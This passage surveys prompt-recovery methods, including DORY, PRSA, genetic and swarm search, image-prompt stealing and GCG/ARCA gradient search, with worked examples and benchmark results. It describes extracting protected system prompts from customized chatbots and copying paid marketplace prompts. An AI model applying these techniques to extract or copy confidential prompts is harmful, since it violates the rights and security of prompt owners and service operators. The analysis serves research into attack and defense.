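RPE treats every word of an observed reply alike. *DORY* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses the probabilities that some services return with the text to identify words that likely came from the prompt. If a prompt mentions soil, for example, the model gives the word "soil" a high probability in the reply.

They measure the uncertainty of an output token as the negative logarithm of its probability. A token with a probability of 0.95 has an uncertainty of 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.30 has an uncertainty of 1.20. Averaging over the whole output gives the length-normalized predictive entropy:

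LN-PE(s, x) = −(1/N) Σ log p(sᵢ | x, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁)

Here s is the output, N is its number of tokens, and x is the hidden prompt. The searcher can compute this without knowing x if the service returned the probabilities with the output.

Gao and colleagues compared this average with how well they recovered the prompt. The correlation was −0.757 for GPT-3.5, −0.742 for Llama-2 Chat and −0.827 for ChatGLM2-6B, an open chat model with six billion parameters. The higher the model's average uncertainty about its output, the worse the recovered prompt tended to be. For two of the models, this pattern appeared only when the uncertainty was divided by N. With the total uncertainty, which grows with the length of the output, the correlation was 0.058 for GPT-3.5 and 0.474 for ChatGLM2-6B, but for Llama-2 Chat it strengthened to −0.889.

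These correlations help predict which prompts will be hard to recover, but the uncertainty of single tokens is more useful for choosing which words to try in a recovered prompt. Output tokens that also appeared in the prompt had 40% to 60.7% lower uncertainty than the rest. Some of that gap may come from words such as "the" and "of", which are easy to predict after almost any prompt and also appear in most prompts.

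DORY turns this into a prompt in four steps:

1. **Draft.** The model sees several examples of outputs paired with their prompts, followed by the observed output, and writes a draft prompt.
2. **Hint.** The model picks out the key sentence of the observed output. DORY keeps the tokens in it whose uncertainty is below the average for the whole output.
3. **Noise.** The model runs the draft, and DORY extracts a hint from the draft's output in the same way. Any token in this second hint that is missing from the first counts as noise.
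4. **Final prompt.** The model sees the observed output, the draft, the hint and the noise, and writes the recovered prompt.

An invented output for the soil prompt shows what the hint looks like. To keep the example short, the whole output is one sentence.

| | Use | a | garden | fork | to | aerate | the | soil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
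| Uncertainty | 0.92 | 0.22 | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The average uncertainty is 0.46, so the hint consists of "a", "to", "aerate", "the" and "soil". Only "aerate" and "soil" are useful for recovering the prompt.

Now suppose the draft was "How do I aerate soil in my garden?". Because the draft mentions a garden, the word "garden" is easy to predict in the draft's output and falls below the threshold there, although it was the hardest word to predict in the observed output. "Garden" therefore counts as noise, which is a reason to leave it out of the final prompt.

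This serves the same purpose as RPE's list of differences, but DORY uses probabilities to find the differences instead of asking a model to describe them. It also revises the prompt only once and does not run the final version to check whether it is better than the draft, so it can return a prompt that is worse.

### How much the hints help

Gao and colleagues tested DORY on 10,000 prompts from each of three collections, with outputs generated at temperature zero. Alpaca and Self-Instruct contain general instructions, and Arxiv Math contains mathematical ones. The most informative comparison is with few-shot guessing, where the model is shown a few examples and asked for the prompt. DORY's draft step does the same thing, so the difference between DORY's results and those of few-shot guessing measures what the hint and noise steps add.

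The table gives results for few-shot guessing, then for DORY. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of the recovered prompt's words that also appear in the hidden prompt, with a penalty if the recovered prompt is too short. ROUGE-L depends on the longest sequence of words that the two prompts share in the same order, and semantic similarity compares their embeddings.

| Model | Prompts | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L | Semantic similarity |
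|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Alpaca | 28.4 → 43.2 | 48.1 → 47.7 | 78.9 → 78.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Self-Instruct | 25.8 → 34.7 | 35.3 → 36.0 | 69.0 → 71.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Arxiv Math | 23.9 → 49.2 | 53.5 → 60.0 | 81.9 → 85.2 |
| Llama-2 Chat | Alpaca | 30.9 → 42.8 | 39.2 → 43.5 | 71.4 → 74.0 |
| Llama-2 Chat | Self-Instruct | 24.9 → 27.5 | 26.8 → 27.5 | 63.7 → 65.6 |
| Llama-2 Chat | Arxiv Math | 25.7 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 41.9 | 75.8 → 76.5 |
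| ChatGLM2-6B | Alpaca | 18.3 → 29.1 | 33.6 → 36.8 | 66.6 → 68.8 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | Self-Instruct | 12.5 → 25.2 | 23.0 → 26.2 | 56.8 → 58.4 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | Arxiv Math | 55.1 → 58.4 | 58.1 → 58.4 | 80.7 → 80.9 |

The 10.82% improvement that Gao and colleagues give as their main result is an average gain of 10.82 points in BLEU-1. The average gains in ROUGE-L and semantic similarity were only 2.2 and 1.7 points. For GPT-3.5 outputs on Alpaca, BLEU-1 rose by almost 15 points while the other two measures fell slightly.

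One likely explanation is that DORY mainly removes surplus words. Cutting them raises BLEU-1 even if the draft already captured the content, but may do little for the other measures. But the hints probably recover some extra content on Arxiv Math with GPT-3.5, where all three measures improved clearly.

Most of the gain came from the hint. For GPT-3.5 outputs on Alpaca, the hint alone raised BLEU-1 from 28.4 to 40.9. The noise step added another 2.4 points but lowered ROUGE-L from 48.5 to 47.7. On Arxiv Math, the hint added 21 points of BLEU-1 and the noise step added 4.

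DORY needs the probabilities from the run that produced the observed output. Someone who finds a marketing plan online has only the text, and several recent commercial models no longer return probabilities. Gao and colleagues did not test GPT-4 because of the cost, so their results don't show whether hints would help a stronger model, whose drafts may need less correction.

### Learning from prompts of the same kind

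Online marketplaces sell prompts for up to $20 each and usually show buyers a sample input and output. The prompt is often a template with a blank for the customer's product or topic. Someone trying to copy it therefore needs a prompt that works for new inputs, and may have only one sample to infer it from.

*PRSA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a template for advertising copy that asks for colloquial language, an attractive title, emoji and tags. Given a sample output about a mobile phone, GPT-3.5 guessed that the prompt asked for engaging advertising copy for a mobile phone. The guess leaves out the template's distinctive requirements and would not work for other products, such as shoes.

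PRSA tries to reduce such omissions by using public prompts from the same category as the hidden one. Yang and colleagues first had a model guess roughly 500 public prompts, then compared the outputs of the guesses with those of the originals. Guesses within a category tended to go wrong in similar ways. Those for email prompts, for example, often missed the theme, style and logical structure.

PRSA uses this regularity to improve later guesses. A model guesses public prompts whose wording is available, compares the outputs, and notes which aspects differ most, such as tone or sentence structure. Over several rounds, these notes become a list for the whole category. When the model guesses a hidden prompt in that category, it is also given the list and uses it to focus on those aspects of the sample.

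A separate step removes words that belong to the sample input. PRSA finds words in the guess that are close in meaning to nouns in the input, as "smartphone" is to "mobile phone", and tries replacing them with blanks. It then runs the shortened prompts and keeps the set of blanks whose output best matches the sample output.

Yang and colleagues tested PRSA on 360 prompts for sale on two marketplaces. They compared its outputs with those of simpler guessing methods, including a direct request to the same model. On average, PRSA's outputs were 95% more similar to the originals in content, as measured by BLEU, 23% more similar in grammar, and 13% more similar in structure. These gains are relative, so a large percentage can reflect a low starting point.

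They also tried 50 customized versions of ChatGPT whose makers said they had added instructions to protect the prompt. PRSA succeeded on up to 48% of them after a single query, while attempts to trick the chatbots into printing their prompts succeeded on 8%. An instruction to keep the prompt secret does little against PRSA, because it works from ordinary replies. The copied prompt had to produce similar outputs but didn't have to match the original wording, so PRSA's successes were functional matches by the standards of Yang and colleagues.

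### Do examples count as training?

DORY and PRSA leave the model's weights unchanged, so neither involves training in the usual sense, but both depend on information from other prompts. PRSA's lists came from 720 prompts, 40 in each of 18 categories. For DORY, someone has to supply example pairs for the draft step and further examples for picking out key sentences, although Gao and colleagues say it works without external resources such as additional prompt datasets.

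The examples can matter more than the rest of the method. Gao and colleagues also tried handwritten requests for the model to reveal the prompt, without examples. With GPT-3.5 on Arxiv Math, the best of these requests reached a ROUGE-L of 27.9. Adding examples raised the score to 53.5, and the hint and noise steps raised it to 60.0, so about four-fifths of the improvement came from the examples.

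Gao and colleagues chose the examples at random, presumably from the same collection as the hidden prompts. Prompts in one collection often resemble one another in length and phrasing, so a few of them can show the model what sort of text to write. Someone trying to recover a single unknown prompt may not have examples that similar to it. The benefit also varies. On Self-Instruct with GPT-3.5, few-shot guessing had a BLEU-1 of 25.8, slightly lower than the 27.9 of the best handwritten request.

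RPE uses no examples of other prompts, so it is the only one of the three that is both training-free and zero-shot. *PTP* trains an inverter from scratch using only data generated by the model it is meant to invert, so it doesn't need an outside collection of prompts. PRSA does need one, but it requires no training.

### Longer prompts and newer models

The tests of RPE and DORY used short prompts and models that are now old. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tried PRSA on 150 system prompts for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They also tried T-GPS, which repeatedly revises a draft prompt using written feedback. The system prompts ranged from role descriptions of about 100 tokens to prompts of more than 4,000 tokens that included tools, rules and safety instructions.

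Both methods recovered the general subject but little of the detail. The average semantic similarity to the hidden prompts was 62.6% for PRSA and 58.5% for T-GPS. Li and colleagues also measured how many of each prompt's key terms the methods recovered, including the chatbot's role, operations and constraints. PRSA recovered 4.8% of them and T-GPS 10.4%. Asking the chatbot for its instructions recovered 16.5%.

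One hidden prompt for a warehouse management bot defined three functions, told the bot to forecast demand when fewer than ten units were left, and set a format for its replies. The search was given a reply in which the bot introduced itself in detail. T-GPS returned a request to outline 16 key functions of an inventory bot. PRSA returned a request for a text in four sections, with blanks in place of many of the subject words.

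Both answers are reasonable guesses at a prompt for writing that self-introduction, but neither is the bot's system prompt. The reply depended on both the system prompt and the searcher's question, and the methods did not separate the two. Li and colleagues suggest that the methods are suited to relatively short user prompts. A self-introduction may also omit details such as the ten-unit threshold, and if it does, further rewriting would not recover them from that reply.

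A newer proposing model does not necessarily solve this problem. Hu and colleagues ran OPRO with GPT-5.4-mini, which is much newer than GPT-3.5, on outputs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The hidden prompt told Qwen to love a particular animal, but the observed outputs were only continuations of number sequences. The prompt had slightly changed the probabilities of the numbers, but a reader would not notice anything in the outputs.

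In each run, GPT-5.4-mini proposed 400 prompts over 50 rounds. The search scored each prompt by how probable it made the observed numbers, which gave finer feedback than the word overlap RPE uses. None of the 20 runs, five for each of four animals, returned a prompt that named the animal. One recovered prompt described "a strict numeric puzzle solver". On fresh outputs from the same hidden prompts, the recovered prompts did worse on average than an empty prompt, with a loss of 0.551 per token compared with 0.523.

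OPRO did much better when the outputs openly reflected the instruction. Hu and colleagues replaced the animal prompt with one that told Qwen to use only numbers made of the digits 6 and 7. All five runs recovered the rule, and 95% of Qwen's numbers followed it under the recovered prompts, compared with 97% under the hidden prompt.

OPRO missed the animal because GPT-5.4-mini saw lists of numbers and proposed instructions about numbers. The sequences contained enough information to identify the animal, since Hu and colleagues' own gradient-based method named it in 18 of 20 runs. The hidden prompts also scored well, with an average loss of 0.410, so OPRO would almost certainly have kept one of them, or a close paraphrase, if GPT-5.4-mini had proposed it.

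## Genetic and other evolutionary search

Random changes to a prompt could produce the animal that GPT-5.4-mini never proposed, but nearly all such changes are useless, so a genetic algorithm tries many of them. It keeps a large population of candidate prompts, combines and alters them at random, and generates more new prompts from the higher-scoring ones. Li and Klabjan's RPE follows a similar loop but uses a language model to alter the prompts.

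### One generation on a short prompt

In *Was it Slander?*, Skapars and colleagues ran their genetic search with a simple ready-made algorithm from DEAP, a Python library for evolutionary computation. The population had 1,000 candidates, each a list of tokens of any length.

Suppose the hidden prompt is again "Name two ways to aerate soil", every word is one token, and there are only four candidates. The scores are invented log probabilities of the observed output, so scores closer to zero are better.

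| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| A: soil lamp aerate river | −38 |
| B: Name seven blue ways | −41 |
| C: tax the garden of | −47 |
| D: yes maybe purple | −60 |

**Selection.** The algorithm picks each parent by tournament, drawing a few candidates at random and keeping the best. If it draws A and C, then B and D, the parents are A and B. Skapars and colleagues drew 15 at a time, which strongly favors good candidates. The best of 1,000 candidates would fill about 15 of the next 1,000 parent places.

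In **crossover**, the parents swap tokens. In the tests, each position had a 30% chance of being swapped. If only the third tokens are swapped, the children are "soil lamp blue river" and "Name seven aerate ways". The second child has three words of the hidden prompt, more than either parent had.

**Mutation.** Each token then has a 10% chance of undergoing one of four equally likely kinds of random edit. Here is what each kind of edit could do to the second child.

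| Edit | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Name seven aerate ways | −36 |
| Replace "seven" | Name copper aerate ways | −37 |
| Insert a token before "ways" | Name seven aerate ticket ways | −40 |
| Delete "seven" | Name aerate ways | −35 |
| Swap "aerate" and "ways" | Name seven ways aerate | −33 |

The algorithm scores the children, which replace their parents, and the next generation begins.

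Deletions and swaps have only a handful of possible outcomes, so they often produce a good one. Replacements and insertions draw from the whole vocabulary, and with GPT-2 the chance of drawing "soil" is one in 50,257. The starting population may already contain the word, but if it has 1,000 random candidates averaging ten tokens each, the chance that any particular token appears in it is only 18%.

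### Moving through sentence embeddings

Replacing a token at random usually destroys whatever meaning it contributed, so a genetic search on tokens has no small steps. Skapars and colleagues also tried particle swarm optimization, which takes small steps through a space of sentence embeddings. Each of 500 candidates, called particles, is a vector of 512 numbers with a position z and a velocity v. In the standard method, both change at every step:

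v ← v + u₁(p − z) + u₂(g − z)

z ← z + v

Here p is the best position this particle has visited, g is the best position any particle has visited, and u₁ and u₂ are random numbers, between 0 and 2 in these tests. For example, if a single coordinate has z = 0.10, v = 0.05, p = 0.30 and g = −0.20, and u₁ is 1 and u₂ is 0.5, the new velocity is 0.05 + 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.10, where the 0.20 term pulls the particle toward p and the −0.15 term pulls it toward g. The particle then moves from 0.10 to 0.20.

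The language model takes text as input, so each vector must be converted into a sentence before it can be scored. This is done with an autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses text into a vector and a decoder trained to rebuild the text from that vector. The autoencoder in these tests was trained on English Wikipedia articles. Its decoder sampled words at random from its predicted probabilities, so the same vector could produce different sentences.

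Encoding text as vectors and decoding it again loses much of the wording. When the genetic search started from copies of the observed outputs, those copies had a word overlap of 40% with the hidden prompts. The swarm started from the same copies, but encoding and decoding reduced the overlap to 11%. A small change to a vector can therefore still change the sentence a lot.

### Thirty prompts and no exact matches

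Skapars and colleagues took their 30 short prompts, with outputs of fewer than 100 tokens, from Chatbot Arena, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their main measure was weak inversion, which a candidate prompt achieves if it makes the observed output at least as probable as the hidden prompt does.

From random starts, the swarm succeeded on 27% of the outputs in 350 minutes, compared with 33% for the genetic search. With progressive scoring, the rates were 31% and 42%. The swarm was also slower, scoring only 42,000 to 46,000 candidates in the 350 minutes.

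The starting candidates mattered more than the method. The next table gives the genetic search's results, as percentages, before and after 200 minutes of scoring full outputs. Word overlap is the token F1 score, which combines precision and recall as ROUGE-1 does.

| Starting candidates | Weak inversion | Word overlap with hidden prompt | Cosine similarity to hidden prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 13 → 31 | 0 → 1 | 70 → 72 |
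| Unrelated tweets | 16 → 31 | 4 → 3 | 70 → 73 |
| Output with words replaced by synonyms | 46 → 63 | 30 → 28 | 87 → 86 |
| Paraphrases of the output | 67 → 73 | 25 → 24 | 82 → 82 |
| Copy of the output | 86 → 99 | 40 → 37 | 87 → 87 |
| One guess from a trained inverter | 53 → 69 | 38 → 35 | 85 → 84 |
| Many guesses from the inverter | 72 → 83 | 41 → 40 | 88 → 87 |

Exact matches were zero in every row, before and after the search.

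Starting the search from tweets worked hardly better than starting from random tokens, which suggests that grammatical English alone helps little. Starting from text related to the output did help. The inverter from Morris and colleagues produced the guesses closest to the hidden prompts, although it may have had an unfair advantage because its training data included Chatbot Arena. Searching from those guesses raised weak inversion by 11 to 16 points but made the wording slightly worse. With many guesses, BLEU, which also rewards matching phrases, fell from 19 to 15.

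The losses are small, but someone with an inverter's guess would have done better to keep it than to search further. The search could replace a correct word with a wrong one if the wrong one made the output more probable.

Running the search longer still produced no exact matches. In a second test, Skapars and colleagues ran it for 2,400 minutes on GPT-2 and Llama-2-Chat, using 50 prompts of up to 64 tokens. Weak inversion kept improving, though slowly after about 500 minutes.

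Random mutation is unlikely to fix the last wrong token in a prompt. If a candidate has nine of ten tokens right, the algorithm must mutate the wrong token (a 10% chance), choose replacement (one in four), draw the right token (one in 50,257 for GPT-2) and leave the other nine alone (39%). By this rough calculation, that happens about once in five million attempts, while the 350-minute runs scored fewer than 100,000 candidates.

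### Why a copy scores so well

A good question usually has many possible answers, so it gives any particular answer a low probability. Suppose an observed output has 12 tokens and the hidden prompt gives each a probability of 0.3. The whole output then has a probability of 0.3¹², or about five in ten million. A prompt that contains the output and gets the model to repeat it might give each token a probability of 0.9. The output's probability is then 0.28, about half a million times higher.

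Skapars and colleagues found that the prompts from the genetic search kept most of the observed output and added text around it that was often unreadable. They suspect that the added text leads the model to repeat what it has just read.

The copy is worthless as a reconstruction because the searcher already had the output. It also doesn't help much with the complaint about the insulting quiz model, since it shows that the model will repeat an insult it is given, and the model would probably do the same with an insult the user had made up.

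The copy also shows a weakness in the similarity measures. Its cosine similarity to the hidden prompt was 87% and its word overlap was 40%, both slightly higher than for the inverter's single guess. Questions and answers share topic words, so a searcher can score well on these measures without inferring anything. BLEU distinguished the copy from the inverter's guess a little better, with scores of 12 and 15 respectively.

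### Evolving prompts for an image

A text-to-image model outputs a picture, so the searcher cannot paste the output into the prompt and has to describe it in words. The search runs each candidate prompt through the image generator and compares the new picture with the target, often using CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors in the same space.

Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEvolver*, use a genetic algorithm in which a vision-language model, which can read both pictures and text, does the crossover and mutation. It works as follows:

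1. The vision-language model looks at the target and writes ten different prompts of about 50 words.
2. To choose each parent, the algorithm draws two prompts at random and keeps the higher-scoring one.
3. The vision-language model compares the two parents. It keeps what they agree on, checks the target wherever they disagree, and writes a single child prompt.
4. One child in ten also undergoes mutation. The model looks for errors, omissions and vague words, and makes one to three changes.
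5. The image generator draws three pictures from each child. The child's score is their average similarity to the target.
6. The best ten of the 20 parents and children survive. After five generations, the algorithm returns the best prompt.

One target showed a lorry on a muddy building site. An early prompt described the white lorry, its blue skip and the company name. The evolved prompt added the number plate, the recycling logos and the "LTD" after the name. A model that can see the target can read the number plate, which a blind search would almost never find.

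RPE's tests did not show whether revising prompts is better than writing more of them. Buchnick and colleagues compared the two. Their baseline had the vision-language model Qwen3-VL write 60 prompts at once and kept the best. Evolution used the same model and also tested 60 prompts. Both methods used the image generator FLUX.2-klein-4B and 100 images from each of five collections. The table shows the results when evolution used CLIP as its score. DreamSim is another measure of image similarity, designed to agree with human judgments.

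| Collection | CLIP, baseline → evolved | DreamSim, baseline → evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Lexica (AI-generated images) | 0.77 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.77 |
| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | 0.79 → 0.83 | 0.76 → 0.75 |
| CelebA (celebrity portraits) | 0.64 → 0.69 | 0.76 → 0.75 |
| Flickr8K (photographs) | 0.77 → 0.82 | 0.76 → 0.75 |
| LAION-400M (web images) | 0.79 → 0.84 | 0.78 → 0.77 |

CLIP similarity rose by 0.04 or 0.05 everywhere, while DreamSim similarity fell by 0.01. When the evolutionary search maximized DreamSim similarity instead, DreamSim similarity rose by 0.01 or 0.02. Part of the gain is therefore specific to the measure being maximized. On most of the measures, the baseline already matched or beat four older methods, including PEZ and CLIP Interrogator, a tool that builds a prompt from a caption and a stock of style phrases.

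The comparison may also overstate evolution's advantage. Buchnick and colleagues report one set of baseline results for all the measures but ran evolution separately for each one. When they repeated the test with an older vision-language model, Qwen-2.5-VL, the average CLIP score rose only from 0.780 to 0.784.

Volunteers slightly preferred pictures from the evolved prompts, choosing them in 521 of 956 comparisons (54.5%), more often than chance would explain. On celebrity portraits, however, they preferred the baseline in 108 of 192 comparisons, perhaps because a single careful description is enough for a face.

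Informed mutation can also miss details. One target showed a man with an undone bow tie, but no prompt in the run mentioned that it was undone, so selection could not favor one that did. Buchnick and colleagues suspect that the model is biased towards the more common way of wearing a bow tie.

### PromptMiner's two phases

PromptEvolver's tests measure how well a prompt recreates an image, and many of the target images were photographs that never had a prompt. In *PROMPTMINER*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated most of their target images from known prompts, so they could also check whether the search had recovered the original prompts.

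PromptMiner first identifies the subject of the target image. It adds a small trainable network to BLIP, an image-captioning model, to adjust BLIP's choice of words. The network is trained to imitate ten of BLIP's own captions of the target, then improved with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the system produces a prompt, the generator makes an image from it, and the reward is the CLIP similarity between that image and the target. The training doesn't require a collection of prompts paired with images.

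A reward that arrives only after the last word says little about which words were good. PromptMiner therefore also gives a small reward after each one:

γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

Φ(sₜ) is CLIP's measure of how well the unfinished prompt at step t matches the target image, and γ, set to 0.98, slightly discounts later rewards. A word that improves the match usually earns a positive extra reward. In the discounted sum of these extra rewards, the intermediate Φ terms cancel and the final step removes the last one, leaving only the starting value, which is the same for every prompt. The extra rewards can therefore speed up learning without changing which prompt is best.

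The second phase adds detail and style. It borrows from fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it many altered inputs.

1. The prompt from the first phase goes into a pool that holds at most five.
2. The algorithm picks a prompt from the pool, mostly favoring high scores but sometimes trying less explored ones.
3. A small vision-language model applies one of five edits. It can rephrase the subject, add visible details to it, write a new description and style, or revise either of those.
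4. The generator draws the new prompt, and CLIP compares the picture with the target.
5. If the pool is over its limit, the lowest-scoring prompt drops out.

This phase stops after 100 generated images. For prompts with style phrases, the first 30 images test only changes to the subject. The limit excludes images from the first phase, where Li and colleagues found that another 100 was a good balance.

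The tests of PromptMiner used 50 prompts from each of three collections and four image generators, making 12 combinations. Its pictures had the highest CLIP similarity in all 12, ahead of the best baseline by 0.03 to 0.08. The baselines included BLIP's captions, descriptions by GPT-4o, and PromptStealer, which trains on a large set of images and prompts.

The prompts themselves improved much less. Li and colleagues measured their similarity to the hidden prompts with SBERT, a sentence-embedding model. PromptMiner was ahead in eight combinations, tied in one and behind in three, and its largest lead was 0.033. On 50 images from unknown generators, PromptMiner's CLIP similarity was 0.863 against 0.803 for the best baseline, but its prompt similarity was 0.545 against 0.544.

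Results with one generator, SDXL-Turbo, show what each phase contributed. Flickr's hidden prompts are plain sentences, and Lexica's include long lists of style phrases.

| Method | Flickr: image similarity | Flickr: prompt similarity | Lexica: image similarity | Lexica: prompt similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP caption, no search | 0.808 | 0.549 | 0.749 | 0.397 |
| CLIP Interrogator, no search | 0.835 | 0.468 | 0.856 | 0.591 |
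| First phase only | 0.859 | 0.559 | 0.832 | 0.440 |
| Mutation only, from a BLIP caption | 0.891 | 0.541 | 0.889 | 0.559 |
| Both phases | 0.910 | 0.603 | 0.911 | 0.591 |

On Flickr, mutation raised the image similarity of BLIP's captions by 0.083 but lowered their prompt similarity by 0.008. This resembles the genetic search on text, which improved its score but lost some of the original wording. On Lexica, mutation raised both similarities, probably because the captions lacked the style phrases in the hidden prompts. However, CLIP Interrogator recovered the Lexica prompts equally well without any search.

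One of the Flickr prompts described a man in glasses who "sits with a drink at a table whilst reading the newspaper". PromptMiner returned "a man wearing glasses sitting at a table, drinking coffee, reading the newspaper". The coffee most likely came from the picture. A prompt that mentions coffee will reproduce that picture better than the original would, so it scores higher even though the original mentioned only "a drink".

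### What informed mutation adds

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Zheng and Fang (2026) compared blind and informed changes. They gave each search a set of images and a prompt that left something out, such as the red tie a president was wearing, and used it to find ten tokens that described what was missing. The score was the CLIP similarity between the extended prompt and the images, so the searches did not have to generate images.

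One genetic search replaced tokens at random. Zheng and Fang's own method, EmbGA, moved a token's embedding part of the way towards that of a random token, then chose the nearest real token, which allows smaller changes. In two other searches, a language model wrote the candidates. A separate model scored how many of the recovered tokens were relevant, giving half credit for indirect references.

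With 100 candidates at a time, the language-model searches had a relevance score of 0.077, compared with 0.035 for random replacement and 0.034 for EmbGA, but their CLIP scores were lower. As in RPE, the language model kept the search among plausible words, even though irrelevant words could score higher.

A larger population made up for some of this. With 4,000 candidates at a time, random replacement reached 0.059 and EmbGA reached 0.088, which is above the language-model searches. The language-model searches stayed at 100 candidates because each candidate needs a call to the language model. Even a score of 0.088 means that fewer than one token in ten was relevant. There were only six hidden concepts, and each language-model search ran once.

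Once the edits are informed, it seems to matter less which edit comes next. Wu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Text-to-Image Models to Prompt Template Stealing*, adapted a method called differential evolution to recover reusable image prompts. The numerical version builds a new candidate from three others:

β = x₁ + F(x₂ − x₃)

Differential evolution takes the difference between two candidates, scales it by a constant factor F, and adds it to a third. Words cannot be subtracted, so when the candidates are text descriptions, a vision-language model lists the style words on which two of them differ, adjusts those words to fit a sample image, and adds them to a third description.

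Zou (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Prompt Template Stealing for Text-to-Image Models*, turned similar operations into four edits and trained a system to choose among them. The system averaged 80.1 out of 100 on five similarity measures for easy templates and 75.5 for hard ones. Choosing edits at random for eight steps and keeping the best result gave 78.1 and 74.9. Zou lacked the resources to repeat the runs, so the 0.6-point gap on hard templates may be noise.

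### How far the image results apply to text

A picture shows much of what its prompt asked for, so a description of the picture is a good first guess at the prompt. Before any search, BLIP's captions had a similarity of up to 0.72 to the hidden prompts. In contrast, a text output such as a list of ways to aerate soil does not describe the instruction to name two of them.

The image score also gives poor candidates partial credit, because any two pictures have some CLIP similarity. In the text experiments, Skapars and colleagues limited the models to at most the 300 most likely tokens at each position. If a candidate prompt left any token of the observed output outside that set, the whole output had probability zero, and a search cannot rank candidates that all score zero. Some of the difference between their results and the image results may therefore come from the score rather than the random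 mutations.

Separating the two would require rerunning the Chatbot Arena test with a language model making the edits and everything else unchanged. The new test would also need several observed outputs per prompt, because a language model can copy an answer into a prompt as easily as a random search can.

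## Gradient-guided token replacement

A searcher with white-box access can use gradients to pick out a few hundred promising replacement tokens and test only those, whereas a genetic search draws replacements at random. Two methods from 2023, GCG and ARCA, work this way. Both were designed to find inputs that make a model produce a chosen output, and prompt recovery uses only their optimizers.

### How a gradient ranks tokens

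Gradients describe the effect of small changes, but tokens are discrete, so the vocabulary contains nothing that is one per cent of the way from "garden" to "soil". Token IDs don't help either, because they are arbitrary labels, and tokens 5,000 and 5,001 may be unrelated.

Inside the model, however, each token becomes an embedding, a vector that the rest of the network works with. A vector can change slightly, so the searcher can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at each position. Suppose that position i holds token a, whose embedding is e_a, and that the gradient there is gᵢ. If token b took its place, the loss would change by roughly

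ΔL ≈ gᵢ · (e_b − e_a)

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results. The formula is a first-order estimate, which assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate from a to b.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to find small changes to a text that would make a classifier mislabel it. The method is fast because one forward pass and one backward pass through the model give an estimate for every token at every position. Testing every single-token replacement in a ten-token prompt would take 502,560 forward passes with GPT-2's vocabulary.

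In a small invented example, the candidate prompt is "Name two ways to aerate garden" and its loss is 52. Each embedding has only two numbers, and the gradient at "garden" is (−3, 1).

| Replacement for "garden" | e_b − e_a | Estimated change | Estimated loss | Loss when tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lawn | (2, 0) | −6 | 46 | 53 |
| soil | (1, −1) | −4 | 48 | 45 |
| earth | (1, 1) | −2 | 50 | 49 |

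The estimate ranks "lawn" first, but a forward pass shows that "lawn" makes the prompt worse and "soil" is the best of the three. "Lawn" is the farthest from "garden", and the estimate becomes less reliable with distance.

The gradient often ranks the wrong token first. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, a 2024 paper on attacking document search, the top-ranked token was the best replacement only 9% of the time, though it was among the ten best 58% of the time. The gradient is therefore accurate enough to shortlist replacements but not to pick the best one.

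### One round of GCG

Andy Zou and colleagues introduced GCG. As a method for recovering prompts, it has six steps:

1. Choose a prompt length, and fill it with random tokens (a cold start) or with a guess (a warm start).
2. Run the prompt together with the observed outputs, and compute the gradient at every position.
3. For each position, shortlist the tokens with the lowest estimated loss.
4. Make a batch of new prompts, each with a single replacement. Draw the position at random, then draw the token at random from that position's shortlist.
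5. Run the new prompts and keep the one with the lowest actual loss.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the match is good enough or the rounds run out.

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) used ten-token prompts with a shortlist of 256 tokens for each position, which allows 2,560 replacements. They tested 256 of these in each round, for up to 50 rounds. If the right token is on the shortlist, a random draw from the list has a 1 in 256 chance of finding it, far higher than the chance for a genetic search that draws from the whole vocabulary.

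In the version of GCG that Skapars and colleagues used, a new prompt replaces the old one only if it scores better. When none does, the gradients and shortlists stay the same, but the next random batch may still contain a better token.

GCG can replace tokens but cannot insert or delete them. Suppose the hidden prompt is "Name two ways to aerate soil" and the candidate is "Name ways to aerate soil now". Inserting "two" and deleting "now" would correct the candidate, but GCG has to replace five of its six words one at a time. The first replacement could produce "Name two to aerate soil now", which may well score worse than the candidate. Melamed and colleagues suggest that future methods should change several tokens at once and let the length vary.

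### Averaged gradients in ARCA

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduces ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent). ARCA updates the prompt one position at a time, from left to right, whereas GCG tests replacements across all positions in every round.

GCG computes its estimate from the gradient at the position's current token, such as "garden". ARCA instead puts several random tokens in that position, takes the gradient for each, and ranks the vocabulary using the average gradient. It then tests the top-ranked tokens, as GCG does.

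Suppose ARCA tries "seven" and "lamp" in place of "garden", and the gradients are (0, 4) and (−2, 2). Their average is (−1, 3). With this gradient, the estimated changes are −2 for "lawn", −4 for "soil" and +2 for "earth", so "soil" now comes first. Jones and colleagues suggest that averaging helps because it reduces the noise in the estimate and describes the loss better at tokens far from the current one.

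Jones and colleagues tested ARCA on the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 by searching for prompts that would produce specific three-token comments. To rule out copying, the prompts could not share any tokens with the comment. Among comments that at least one run of any method produced, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 29% for AutoPrompt, an older method that uses a single gradient. Since the output was fixed, they credit the difference to averaging gradients.

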